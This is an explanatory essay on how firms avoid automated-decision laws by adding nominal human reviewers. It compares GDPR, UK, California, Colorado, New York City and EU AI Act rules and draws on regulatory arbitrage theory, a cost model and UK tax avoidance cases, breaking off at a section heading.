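# Regulatory arbitrage around human-in-the-loop requirements for AI

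## The rules on automated decisions and where their boundary lies

Employers, lenders, landlords and government agencies use software to score, rank and reject applicants. Several legislatures have given applicants rights in response, such as the right to know that software played a part or to have a person reconsider the case. Many of these laws apply only if no human took part in the decision, or if no human played a meaningful part. A firm can therefore try to avoid these duties by adding a person to the process without changing its software.

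Suppose a woman in Rotterdam applies for a job as a warehouse supervisor. The employer's software scores 400 applications and recommends rejecting everyone below the top 20. She comes 57th. If the software emails her the rejection that night, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives her the right to have a human look at her case, to give her side and to contest the result. Suppose instead that the email goes out the next morning, after a recruiter opens a screen with 380 names on it and clicks "approve". Nobody has read her application, and the score and the cut-off have not changed, but the employer can now argue that a person made the decision and that she therefore has none of those rights.

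If the employer added the click to escape Article 22, it engaged in regulatory arbitrage, which means restructuring an activity so that a lighter rule applies while its economic substance stays much the same. The recruiter is a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in an individual decision made with an algorithm, whether or not that person is effective. Because the recruiter's click has no real influence on outcomes, it is only nominal review, or rubber-stamping. Meaningful human involvement would need someone who considers the case and has the authority, competence and information to change the outcome.

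How well the manoeuvre works depends on how legislators wrote the rule. A form-based rule applies according to a label, a legal structure or whether a step is present. If a law covered every rejection that lacked a human signature, the employer could avoid it by adding the click. A function-based rule applies according to what an arrangement does, for instance what determines the outcome. If a law covered every rejection determined by a score, it would still apply to the employer after the click. Most real statutes fall somewhere between the two, and the six below set the boundary in different places.

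| Rule | Trigger | Duties that follow | What takes a firm outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 (since May 2018) | A decision "based solely on automated processing" with legal or similarly significant effects | A lawful exception; human intervention, a chance to comment, a way to contest | Human involvement in the decision, or only minor effects |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D (since 5 February 2026) | A significant decision with "no meaningful human involvement" | Information, a chance to comment, human intervention, a way to contest; stricter limits for sensitive data | Meaningful human involvement |
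| California ADMT regulations (compliance from 1 January 2027) | Technology that serves to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making in a significant decision | Notice before use; access to information; an opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions | A reviewer who passes a three-part test, or a business below the size thresholds |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | An output that is a "non-de minimis factor" and "affects the outcome" of a consequential decision | Notice; an explanation after an adverse outcome; correction of data; human review on request | An output with no real influence, or a listed exclusion |
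| New York City Local Law 144 (enforcement since July 2023) | A tool that serves to "substantially assist or replace" discretion in hiring or promotion | Yearly independent bias audit, published summary, notice to candidates | Giving the output no more weight than another criterion and never letting it overrule other conclusions |
| EU AI Act, Articles 6 and 14 (from 2 December 2027 for listed uses) | A system intended for a listed high-risk use, such as recruitment | Human oversight, risk management, documentation and more | A narrow procedural or preparatory task, without profiling |

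### Europe and the United Kingdom

Article 22 applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects her in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as how well she will work. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without any human intervention as an example, so the Rotterdam applicant should have little trouble meeting the condition on effects. The EU's Court of Justice read "decision" broadly in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scoring. The employer's best argument is therefore that the decision was not based "solely" on automated processing, a term the regulation does not define.

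When all three conditions hold, the employer may not decide this way unless the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant, EU or national law authorises it, or she has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the employer must still at least let her obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards. Tighter limits apply to decisions using sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. The employer must also tell applicants that it decides this way and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. These rules apply only when Article 22's conditions are met, so if a click counts as human involvement, none of them apply, though the GDPR's general duties on fairness, access and lawful processing still do.

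The European Commission has proposed rewriting the first two paragraphs of the article. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a negotiating draft of 20 February, includes the proposal. The new wording would state explicitly that solely automated decisions are lawful when one of the exceptions applies. It would also let a firm rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. An employer could then openly automate its rejections without having to show that no recruiter could make them. That would weaken one motive for adding a nominal reviewer. Other motives would remain, because the article would still apply only to "solely" automated decisions and would still require safeguards for them. Until the Parliament and the Council adopt an amendment, the original text applies.

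Britain has already changed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explains that a decision is now solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. The statute therefore sets a standard for the quality of human involvement, which the EU text lacks. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far profiling produced the decision. The *Data Protection Act 2018* uses the same definition in its rules for police and other law-enforcement bodies, but those rules cover only decisions with adverse effects. Under both sets of rules, ministers can make regulations declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement, which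 could make the boundary clearer but also easier to design around.

Britain has also loosened its rules on decisions that count as automated. The old article barred solely automated significant decisions unless an exception applied. The new articles keep a bar mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. For most others, an employer may automate on an ordinary legal basis if it informs people about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Rotterdam applicant would have a better case on paper if she had applied in Leeds, because it is hard to see how one click on 380 unread applications could be meaningful human involvement, but she would still have to find out that this is what happened.

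### California, Colorado and New York

California regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT) under its consumer privacy law. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a commentary for a privacy professionals' association, a system counts as ADMT only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. It meets that test only if the business uses its output to make a significant decision "without human involvement". Significant decisions are those that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare.

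A reviewer counts as human involvement only if he or she meets all of these conditions:

- knows how to interpret and use the output
- reviews and analyses the output along with any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The recruiter with the 380 names plainly has the authority and may have the knowledge, but the review is missing. Although this rule is much better than one that only requires a signature, a firm whose reviewer passes the test is not using ADMT and so does not have to give an ADMT notice. The applicant would not be told that software ranked her, and the firm holds the evidence about the reviewer's training and conduct.

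The rules cover only businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. In hiring, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, a business need not offer an opt-out or a human appeal if it uses the technology solely to assess a candidate's ability to perform and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A Californian applicant might therefore get notice and access to information but have no right to a human decision, even when the system is fully automated.

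Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, ADMT covers output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person. The duties apply when the output materially influences a consequential decision, which means it must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Human sign-off is not part of the test, so the software that put the applicant 57th would be covered whether or not a recruiter clicked. She would be entitled to receive a notice, to get a plain-language account of the software's role within thirty days of the rejection, and to correct wrong data. She could also ask for "meaningful human review", which the employer must provide to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training, authority to override the output and enough information about it.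 The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence and may not default to the system's output.

This function-based rule becomes more formal in its exclusions. It excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses, fraud prevention, advertising, routine scheduling, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning. It also excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. A chatbot is excluded if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. The chatbot exclusion therefore depends partly on the wording of a contract or policy. Summaries are also harder to classify than scores, because a summary of 400 applications can favour some candidates without ranking anyone.

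CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, told Colorado that the state's threshold is "significantly lower" than California's and asked for rules to tighten it. The Attorney General has the power to clarify "materially influence" through presumptions and examples. According to the office's rulemaking page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, it filed draft rules on 11 August 2026, set a hearing for 26 October and must adopt final rules before 1 January 2027. An example in the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), is directly relevant to the recruiter's click. In it, software does not recommend a developer for promotion, and the employer owes her a disclosure even though two human reviewers check the recommendation.

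The difficult cases are those where a reviewer agrees with the software, because the reviewer may have deferred to it or both may have been right. According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, the interim draft of 6 October would have the state presume material influence if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it and it was "consistent with the outcome". A firm could rebut this presumption with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a law firm's commentary on the August draft, illustrates where such a presumption would apply with the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires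 from the top of it.

Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the same answer independently, and that it removes the firm's incentive to pay for the review. The objection has some merit, since the draft would make firms document ordinary agreement. But a reviewer who worked independently will often leave a record that rebuts the presumption, and only the firm could produce it. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, joined two consumer groups in pressing for stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing.

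A lawsuit may delay enforcement of SB 26-189 beyond its 1 January start date. The AI company xAI sued over Colorado's earlier AI statute, which was replaced by SB 26-189 before taking effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), a law firm's account, quotes the resulting court order, which bars the Attorney General from enforcing either act over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended. Only the Attorney General can enforce the new act, and individuals have no right to sue under it, so if the order is still in place on 1 January, firms will have duties that nobody can yet enforce.

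New York City's Local Law 144 covers only hiring and promotion. The council wrote a fairly broad trigger, reaching tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions, but the city's consumer and worker protection department narrowed it by rule. A tool now counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, weights that output more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. The recruiter's click would not help the employer here, because nobody considered anything except the score. But the employer could avoid the law by changing the weights. An employer who interviews every applicant and gives the score, the interview and a work sample a third each has no covered tool and owes no bias audit. If the score alone decides who reaches the interview, however, the tool is covered, because the law applies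 to screening as well as the final choice.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties depend on a system's intended use, so they apply before anyone has made a decision with it. Its list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Under Article 14, the company that builds such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-trust it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The employer that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Rotterdam employer cannot avoid these duties by adding a human, because the duties already require human oversight.

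Under Article 6(3), a system on the high-risk list escapes that classification if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions, and does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already completed, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Software that converts CVs into a uniform format would probably qualify. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and scoring applicants on their probable performance is profiling. The provider, which has the most to gain from avoiding the classification, makes the first assessment itself and documents it.

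Employers do not have to meet any of these high-risk duties yet. The duties were due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is now 2 August 2028.

### Rules that a human switches off and rules that require one

Article 22 of the GDPR, its British successor and California's regulations on automated decisions stop applying when a human is sufficiently involved. They differ in what they require of that human, but under each of them a firm gains by showing that a person made the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight. Claiming that a human was involved doesn't exempt a firm from it, so the firm is tempted to provide the cheapest oversight that will comply.

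Some laws use human involvement both to decide whether their rules apply and as a safeguard when they do. Article 22 does not apply if a human is involved at the time of the decision, but where it does apply, it requires human involvement afterwards. The Rotterdam case is odd because the applicant whose file a recruiter barely checked may have less claim to a real review than the applicant whose file no one touched. Colorado's act avoids that result because its trigger is the system's influence on the decision, and it then requires human review on request. The interim draft still allows human involvement to take a decision outside the rules, since independent review can rebut the presumption, but the firm bears the burden of proof.

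An older Colorado law, the state's privacy act, distinguishes three levels of human participation. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that a business must honour a person's request to opt out of profiling for a significant decision if the processing is solely automated or merely "human reviewed". It may refuse if the processing is "human involved", provided that it gives the person certain information about the decision. Under the act's regulations, "human involved" means that someone meaningfully considered the data or the output and had authority to change the result. The recruiter's click would probably count only as review, so it would not allow the employer to refuse an opt-out request.

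Both kinds of rule can also apply to a single hiring process. From December 2027, an employer in Rotterdam that ranks applicants with high-risk software will need a trained person with authority to oversee it. If that person signs off on rejections, the employer can use this as proof that its decisions are not solely automated and that Article 22 does not apply. An applicant loses little if the overseer really considers each case, because a human has then made the decision. But if the overseer just clicks through 380 names, the arrangement may satisfy the AI Act on paper and deprive the applicant of the right to ask for a more careful review.

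## Why firms restructure around a legal boundary

### Complying in order to avoid

An employer can respond to a law like Article 22 in several ways. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001), which draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators in Britain and Australia, describes four responses to a tax bill. Some people pay willingly (committed compliance), some complain but pay anyway (capitulative compliance), and some hide income or invent expenses (non-compliance). Those who can afford good advice may choose creative compliance, in which their lawyers rearrange their affairs to keep to the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. An employer that has a recruiter click "approve" on 380 unread names is complying creatively, while one that tells applicants about its scoring software and hears their appeals is complying in one of the first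 two ways.

Creative compliance is attractive because the firm can deny that it broke the law. Nobody knows whether the firm is right until a court rules, and often nobody brings a case. Even if the firm loses, it has misapplied the law instead of ignoring it, which usually spares it the penalties and stigma of fraud.

McBarnet found that the technique works particularly well against precise rules, because advisers can treat the wording as "recipes for avoidance" and look for gaps, exemptions and rigid thresholds. When British employers could no longer avoid national insurance by paying bonuses in shares, for example, they began paying them in fine wine. The laws on automated decisions offer similar openings, such as Colorado's exclusion for chatbots with the right acceptable use policy and New York's test of how heavily an employer weights a score. Picciotto (2004), in *Constructing Compliance*,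 a workshop draft on international tax, summarises McBarnet's finding that formalism, or reliance on clearly defined rules and the legal form of transactions, moves avoidance to a new level without preventing it.

Broader wording helps, but advisers can gradually turn it back into narrow rules. Firms ask how a principle applies to them, regulators reply with examples, and advisers then treat the examples as new rules. McBarnet saw this happen in tax and accounting, and it could easily happen to "meaningful human involvement". If a regulator published an example in which three minutes per file was enough, many firms would design their reviews to last three minutes. McBarnet concludes that changing the law will not be enough while firms and their advisers see it as material they can shape to suit their interests.

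Picciotto (2007), in the published version of *Constructing Compliance*, thinks this picture assumes too much agreement, because saying that someone kept to the letter of a rule but defeated its spirit supposes that everyone knows what the rule requires. He argues that a rule's meaning partly emerges from dealings between officials, the people they regulate and professional advisers. Someone an official regards as an avoider may sincerely believe that he has complied. His 2004 draft gives the example of the Vestey family, meat importers who fought the British tax authority for decades and saw themselves as seeking equal treatment with foreign competitors.

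Picciotto's point is fair for intermediate cases. An employer whose recruiters read the borderline applications and approve the other rejections in bulk may honestly think that people are making the decisions. That is much harder to believe of an employer whose recruiter reads nothing. Picciotto's argument also implies that early practice matters. If many firms adopt ten-second reviews and no regulator objects, they will have some basis for claiming that a ten-second review meets the requirement. McBarnet observed something close to this in tax, where advisers could treat an agency's failure to challenge a scheme as an endorsement and build on it.

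### The gap and the frictions

Victor Fleischer, a law professor, explains avoidance with less reliance on attitudes. He traces regulatory arbitrage to a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment, according to the abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010). Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, recounts Fleischer's example of a company that could keep its managers in check most cheaply by incorporating in Delaware but chooses Bermuda to save tax. This is rational as long as the tax saving exceeds the extra cost of doing business that way.

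Pollman also describes the legal scholar Annelise Riles's distinction between jurisdictional arbitrage, which exploits differences between places, and categorical arbitrage, which exploits differences between legal labels for similar activities. The Bermuda company engages in jurisdictional arbitrage, while the Rotterdam employer engages in categorical arbitrage, since its hiring process stays in the same city under the same law and only the legal category of its decisions changes.

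Fleischer wanted to know why firms don't do this more often, and he identified legal, transactional, professional, ethical and political constraints. Most of them look weak in the case of a nominal reviewer:

- Transaction costs can be high when a company restructures a merger, but adding an approval screen to hiring software costs very little.
- Professional and ethical constraints depend on lawyers who care about their reputations or their consciences. Fleischer thought these might be almost trivial in practice, although Jordan Barry, another law professor, replied that professional constraints do shift some deals. A product manager can add an approval button without asking a lawyer.
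- Political constraints affect firms that need officials' goodwill for a later approval, which few employers do when they reject job applicants.

The main remaining constraints are therefore legal, such as anti-avoidance rules and tests of economic substance. Pollman adds social licence, meaning the public's acceptance of a business. London's transport authority refused Uber a new licence in 2017, partly because companies in the Uber group had used software to evade enforcement in other places. Uber regained its licence only after agreeing to new oversight. But the public can react only to arbitrage it can see, as Pollman points out, and a rejected job applicant usually doesn't know whether a recruiter read her file or clicked past it.

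Competition will not remove the incentive either. In ordinary financial arbitrage, traders buy an asset where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive until the prices meet. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, argues that regulatory arbitrage does not end this way. In one of his examples, a financial institution has a regulatory cost of $1 for holding a $100 share, but only 50 cents for a derivative that puts it in the same economic position. Trading cannot close the 50-cent gap because the rules create it, so it will last as long as the rules differ. Similarly, an employer's saving from a nominal reviewer doesn't shrink when competitors copy the method, and a competitor that pays for real reviews has higher costs every year.

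### Rules and standards

If precise rules are so easy to avoid, legislators might prefer to write only broad standards. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses the economics of that choice. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court or agency decides what a standard requires afterwards. For example, "at least three minutes per file" is a rule, and "meaningful human involvement" is a standard. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards usually cost more to apply because each firm has to predict what a court will decide and each court has to determine what the standard requires.

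This suggests using rules where the same question comes up many times, as in hiring and lending. Lawmakers draft a rule once, while firms and courts would have to interpret a standard again and again. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply how it applies to them, but a firm that wants to avoid the rule can find out just as cheaply. Rules also tend to cover some cases they shouldn't and miss others they should. Requiring three minutes of review, for example, is too much for a lorry-driving applicant without a licence and perhaps too little for a candidate with an unusual career.

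Kaplow (2012) explains in *General Characteristics of Rules* that a law's precision is separate from when its content is decided. Whether the law is based on form or function is also separate from that timing. A legislature could announce in advance that its law covers every application that a score eliminates before anyone reads it. That would be a fairly precise rule in Kaplow's sense, but one based on function. Lawmakers therefore don't have to give up rules to stop firms from escaping the law by adding a human click.

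*Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models the choice between rules and standards when the regulator doesn't know what compliance costs each firm. Under a standard, firms act first, and the regulator infers their costs from what they do and then sets a more suitable requirement. Firms that guessed wrong must pay to adjust. Standards therefore do better relative to rules when adjustment is cheap and compliance costs are uncertain. Both conditions probably fit human review quite well, since a firm can lengthen its reviews more easily than it can rebuild a factory, and regulators have little idea what a good review costs.

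In the model, a firm that is large relative to the market chooses its conduct to influence the eventual standard, which it could not do under a rule. If a few big recruitment platforms gave their reviewers ten seconds per case, a regulator might infer that longer reviews were impractical.

Picciotto favours combining general principles that state the purpose of the law with detailed rules beneath them. The 2004 draft discusses a version by the regulation scholar John Braithwaite in which only the principles are binding. Under that version, a firm that satisfied every item on a review checklist but ignored the checklist's purpose could still lose a case.

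### Incentives to add a human and to remove one

Laws that mention automation only partly determine whether a firm puts a person in the process. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) found that many laws affect the choice, often by accident.

A firm can gain by adding a human to an automated decision. It may face lighter regulation, as under Article 22 of the GDPR or the American rules that exempt some clinical software if a health professional can review its recommendations. It may also shift liability to the human. If a doctor follows an algorithm's mistaken diagnosis, a court is more likely to hold the doctor liable than the developer, although the law is unsettled. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Crootof and colleagues note that the person can serve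 this purpose without any effective way to change the decision.

The third gain, protection from legal challenge, matters mainly to American public bodies, which must follow fair procedures when they take away someone's job or benefits. Teachers in Houston successfully argued that an algorithm used to evaluate them violated due process because they could not find out how their scores were calculated. Having a human in the process makes such a claim harder to win.

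Other laws encourage firms and agencies to remove people from the process. The US National Security Agency reportedly limited human review of surveillance material on the theory that sorting by a machine was not a "search" under the Constitution. YouTube reportedly automates copyright takedowns partly because using a human reviewer would raise expectations of a costly fair use analysis. Where the law doesn't address the question, speed and volume also encourage automation. In the first three months of 2020, YouTube removed about 6.1 million videos, about 5.7 million of them through automated flagging.

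Liability can also turn human review into a formality. Crootof and colleagues discuss a prediction by Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau that medical software may become good enough for courts to treat following it as the standard of care. A doctor who overrode the software would then risk a malpractice claim if the patient came to harm. Doctors would remain in the loop but defer to it more and more, and their skills would fade. This still seemed some way off in 2023, but review could become nominal in this way without anyone planning to avoid a rule.

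Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how the task is defined, and firms have some choice about that. Crootof and colleagues use the example of a lift. If the task is moving the car between floors, no human is involved, but if it includes choosing the floor, the passenger is the operator. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, whose work they discuss, make a similar point about Article 22. If it is applied only to the final decision, it may miss earlier automated steps that determine what the final decision-maker sees. For example, if software cuts 400 applicants to 20 and a recruiter carefully interviews those 20, the recruiter has made real decisions about them, but the software has rejected the other 380. The SCHUFA judgment later narrowed this gap in Article 22.

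### An illustrative cost model

A simple model shows how large the incentive can be. All its figures are illustrative. Suppose a firm makes 100,000 decisions a year, pays reviewers $30 an hour and has three options:

- Nominal review (N): a reviewer spends five seconds clicking on each case. This takes 139 hours and costs about $4,200 a year, plus the expected sanction (E).
- Genuine review (G): a reviewer spends ten minutes on each case. This takes 16,667 hours and costs $500,000.
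- Open automation (C): the firm uses no reviewer and complies with the rules on automated decisions, which costs $200,000.

The expected sanction, E, is the yearly chance that an authority punishes the firm, multiplied by what the punishment would cost. Nominal review is the cheapest option when N + E is less than both C and G. C is the smaller of the two here, so the firm will choose nominal review unless E exceeds $200,000 minus $4,200, or about $196,000. If the chance of punishment were 2% a year, the punishment would have to cost about $9.8 million to change the firm's choice.

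If E rises above $196,000, the firm drops the click and complies as an automated decision-maker rather than switching to genuine review, because this costs less than half as much as reading the files. Heavier sanctions alone would therefore give applicants notice and a chance to appeal, but would not lead the firm to have a person read every application before a decision. That may be a good result, since most applicants might prefer a reliable appeal to a hurried first reading.

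Each kind of reform changes a different part of the calculation:

| Reform | What changes | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Higher penalties, more inspections, or a burden of proof on the firm | E rises | The click stops paying once E passes about $196,000 |
| Lighter duties for automated decisions | C falls | At C = $50,000, the click stops paying once E passes about $46,000 |
| A minimum review time of 30 seconds | N rises | The click costs $25,000, and the threshold for E falls to $175,000 |
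| Better case files and tools for reviewers | G falls | Genuine review costs less than open automation if it takes under four minutes |
| Duties that depend on the software's influence | The firm owes C with or without the click | The click saves nothing |
| A requirement that a human review every case | Open automation is no longer an option | The threshold for E rises to about $496,000 |

The last row shows how strongly a firm can be tempted to provide cheap oversight when a law requires a human. The firm compares a click that costs $4,200 with a review that costs $500,000, so it has more to gain from pretending to review than a firm that can comply in another way. The row on the software's influence describes a trigger like Colorado's, which removes the reward for the click but gives the firm a new reason to argue that its software had no real influence.

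The cheapest way to comply also depends on volume. At ten minutes a case, genuine review costs $5 per decision. If open automation costs $200,000 a year regardless of volume, genuine review is cheaper for any firm with fewer than 40,000 cases a year. Such a firm might still prefer nominal review if it expected no sanction. This suggests that regulators should worry most about nominal review at high volumes, where genuine review is expensive.

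The model leaves out some benefits and costs. A nominal reviewer who absorbs liability or deters legal challenges is worth more to the firm than the table shows, while a firm that fears bad publicity has more to lose. Genuine review may also prevent expensive mistakes, such as rejecting good candidates or refusing loans to people who would repay. In this example, it would have to save the firm more than $3 per case to be a better choice than open automation.

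### When adding a human is what the law intended

An obvious objection to calling any of this avoidance is that lawmakers who apply special duties only to decisions made without humans presumably want firms to use humans, so a firm that adds one has done what they wanted. Nobody accuses a shop of arbitrage when it stops handing out plastic bags and no longer pays a levy on them, because the levy was meant to reduce the number of bags.

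The objection holds when the new human makes a difference, but not when the reviewer approves whatever the software recommends. A firm with such a reviewer is like a shop that prints "reusable" on the same bags and keeps handing them out. Adding a human is the intended response, rather than avoidance, if that person can change outcomes and sometimes does because of what they find in a file. Being able to change outcomes requires authority, competence, information and enough time. Similarly, EU guidance that Crootof and colleagues quote treats a decision as solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles "without any actual influence on the result".

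The criterion doesn't depend on motive. An employer that hired reviewers to read every application purely to escape the duties in Article 22 would not be engaging in arbitrage, because it would have changed how it treats people. Partnoy would give motive more weight. He objects to the common description of regulatory arbitrage as "perfectly legal" and wants scholars to ask, among other things, whether the people involved reasonably believed they should receive the lighter treatment. That question seems sensible when an authority sets a penalty, but it is less useful for deciding whether a rejected applicant has a right to human intervention, since her position is the same whether the employer acted deliberately or carelessly.

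It is also not suspicious in itself for a firm to describe the same recruiter as an overseer under the AI Act and as the decision-maker under the GDPR. In *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies*, Cauble (2017) considers financial instruments that count as debt for tax purposes and as equity for bank capital rules, and concludes that inconsistency is not necessarily a problem in itself.

Lawmakers may not always want humans to change outcomes. Crootof and colleagues list many other roles for a human in the loop, including protecting people's dignity, slowing a process down and providing someone to hold accountable. A person who explains a refusal and listens to the applicant may do some good even without the power to reverse it. The criterion would be too strict for a law with only that aim. But Article 22 and its British successor let people contest decisions, which would be pointless if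 nobody could alter them, and California's test expressly requires authority to change the decision.

The criterion is also hard to apply because, as in the dispute over Colorado's draft rules, how often a reviewer agrees with the software proves little. A reviewer who reads every file and overrides 1% of the recommendations may be doing excellent work if the software is right 99% of the time, but one who rejects 1% at random has the same override rate without reviewing anything. The right test is whether the reviewer's decisions depend on the contents of the files, which a firm could check by placing known errors among them.

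Human involvement also has to apply to each person's case, not to the process as a whole. Suppose the Rotterdam recruiter carefully reads the 20 applications just below the cut-off, reverses three of the rejections and approves the other 360 in bulk. The employer could truthfully report that she changes outcomes. But the applicant who came 57th is among the 360, and software alone decided that applicant's case.

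## Evidence from tax avoidance

For about ninety years, tax authorities have dealt with people who change the legal category of a transaction and little else. Early tax law often depended on whether a particular step had taken place, as Article 22 does. Courts and legislators have since tried several ways of examining a transaction's substance as well as its form, and economists have measured some of the results.

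### From single steps to whole transactions

Around 1930 the Duke of Westminster signed deeds promising his gardener and other servants weekly payments for seven years. They kept working for him, and he expected them to claim only the part of their usual wages that the payments didn't cover. He could deduct the deed payments, but not wages, from the income on which he owed surtax, an extra tax on high incomes. The tax authority argued that the payments were really wages. In the Duke of Westminster case (1936), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took the deeds at face value and found for the Duke. Duff (2009), in *Tax Avoidance in the 21st Century*, quotes the case's famous principle that "[e]very man is entitled if he can to order his affairs" so as to owe less tax. A court that read Article 22 in the same way would accept the Rotterdam recruiter's click, because a human did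 approve the rejections.

By the 1970s promoters were selling schemes in which every step was legally genuine. W. T. Ramsay, a farming company, bought one after making a taxable gain on the sale of a farm. In simplified, round figures it worked like this:

1. The company borrows £600,000 from a finance house. It spends £200,000 on shares in a new company and lends the new company £400,000 in two loans of £200,000, each at 11% interest.
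2. The loan terms let the lender, once only, cut the interest on one loan and raise it on the other by the same amount. The company cuts loan A to zero and raises loan B to 22%.
3. Loan B is now worth much more. The company sells it to another participant in the scheme for £380,000 and claims that its £180,000 profit is tax-free, because the law exempts gains on ordinary debts.
4. The new company repays loan A at its face value of £200,000 and pays the buyer of loan B £380,000. It started with £600,000, so it has £20,000 left.
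5. The farming company sells its shares in the new company for £20,000. They cost £200,000, so it claims a loss of £180,000 and sets this against the gain on the farm.

The farming company has paid out £600,000 and received the same amount back, in sums of £380,000, £200,000 and £20,000. It repays the finance house and is left with the money it started with, less fees and interest. At a tax rate of 30%, the paper loss saves it £54,000 in tax.

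In Ramsay (1981), a court that examined the steps one at a time would have had to allow the loss. The Lords instead read them as one planned transaction, which produced neither a gain nor a loss. Prebble and Prebble, in *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance*, describe the doctrine, in what they admit is a simplification, as letting a court decide whether a series of transactions has any economic purpose other than avoiding tax. On the same reading, the score, the cut-off and the bulk approval in Rotterdam are one process, and the score determines its result.

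Tax avoidance schemes could still succeed after Ramsay. Bowater, a property company, wanted to sell land for about £250,000 when a tax applied to development gains above £50,000. It first sold a one-fifth share to each of five sister companies for £36,000. Each then sold its share to the buyer for £50,000, for a gain of £14,000, well under the threshold. Prebble and Prebble point out that the first five sales left the land with the same ultimate owners, but the House of Lords accepted those sales as genuine in 1988 because the final sale had not been certain when Bowater split the land.

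Two House of Lords judgments given on the same day in 2004 clarified the limits. In Barclays Mercantile v Mawson, a leasing company bought a gas pipeline from the Irish state gas company for about £91 million and leased it back. The purchase money moved in a circle and ended up as security for the rent. The Lords still allowed the lessor its deductions, because the statute required only that a lessor had spent money on equipment for its leasing trade, and this one had. They explained that Ramsay was a way of interpreting statutes, not a general power to strike down avoidance. A court must first work out what the statute covers and then look at the facts realistically. Duff quotes the tax scholar Judith Freedman, who wrote that the law on these deductions is "quite deliberately not based on economic reality".

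The second case, Scottish Provident, concerned an insurer and a bank that gave each other options that were expected to cancel out. To escape Ramsay, they set one price so that there was a real chance they would not. The Lords ignored that chance because it had no commercial purpose. An employer that told its recruiter to reverse a few rejections at random, so that the recruiter's approval was never quite certain, would be doing something similar.

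As in tax cases, courts applying laws on automated decisions can look past form only as far as the statute's wording lets them. Britain's phrase "no meaningful human involvement" gives a court more room to do this than the EU's "solely". Even reading a statute in light of its purpose does not stop every avoidance scheme. In Mayes v Revenue and Customs Commissioners (2011), Lord Justice Toulson of the Court of Appeal reluctantly agreed to a decision for the taxpayer while admitting that the result "instinctively seems wrong" (quoted in Prebble and Prebble).

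### Economic substance in the United States

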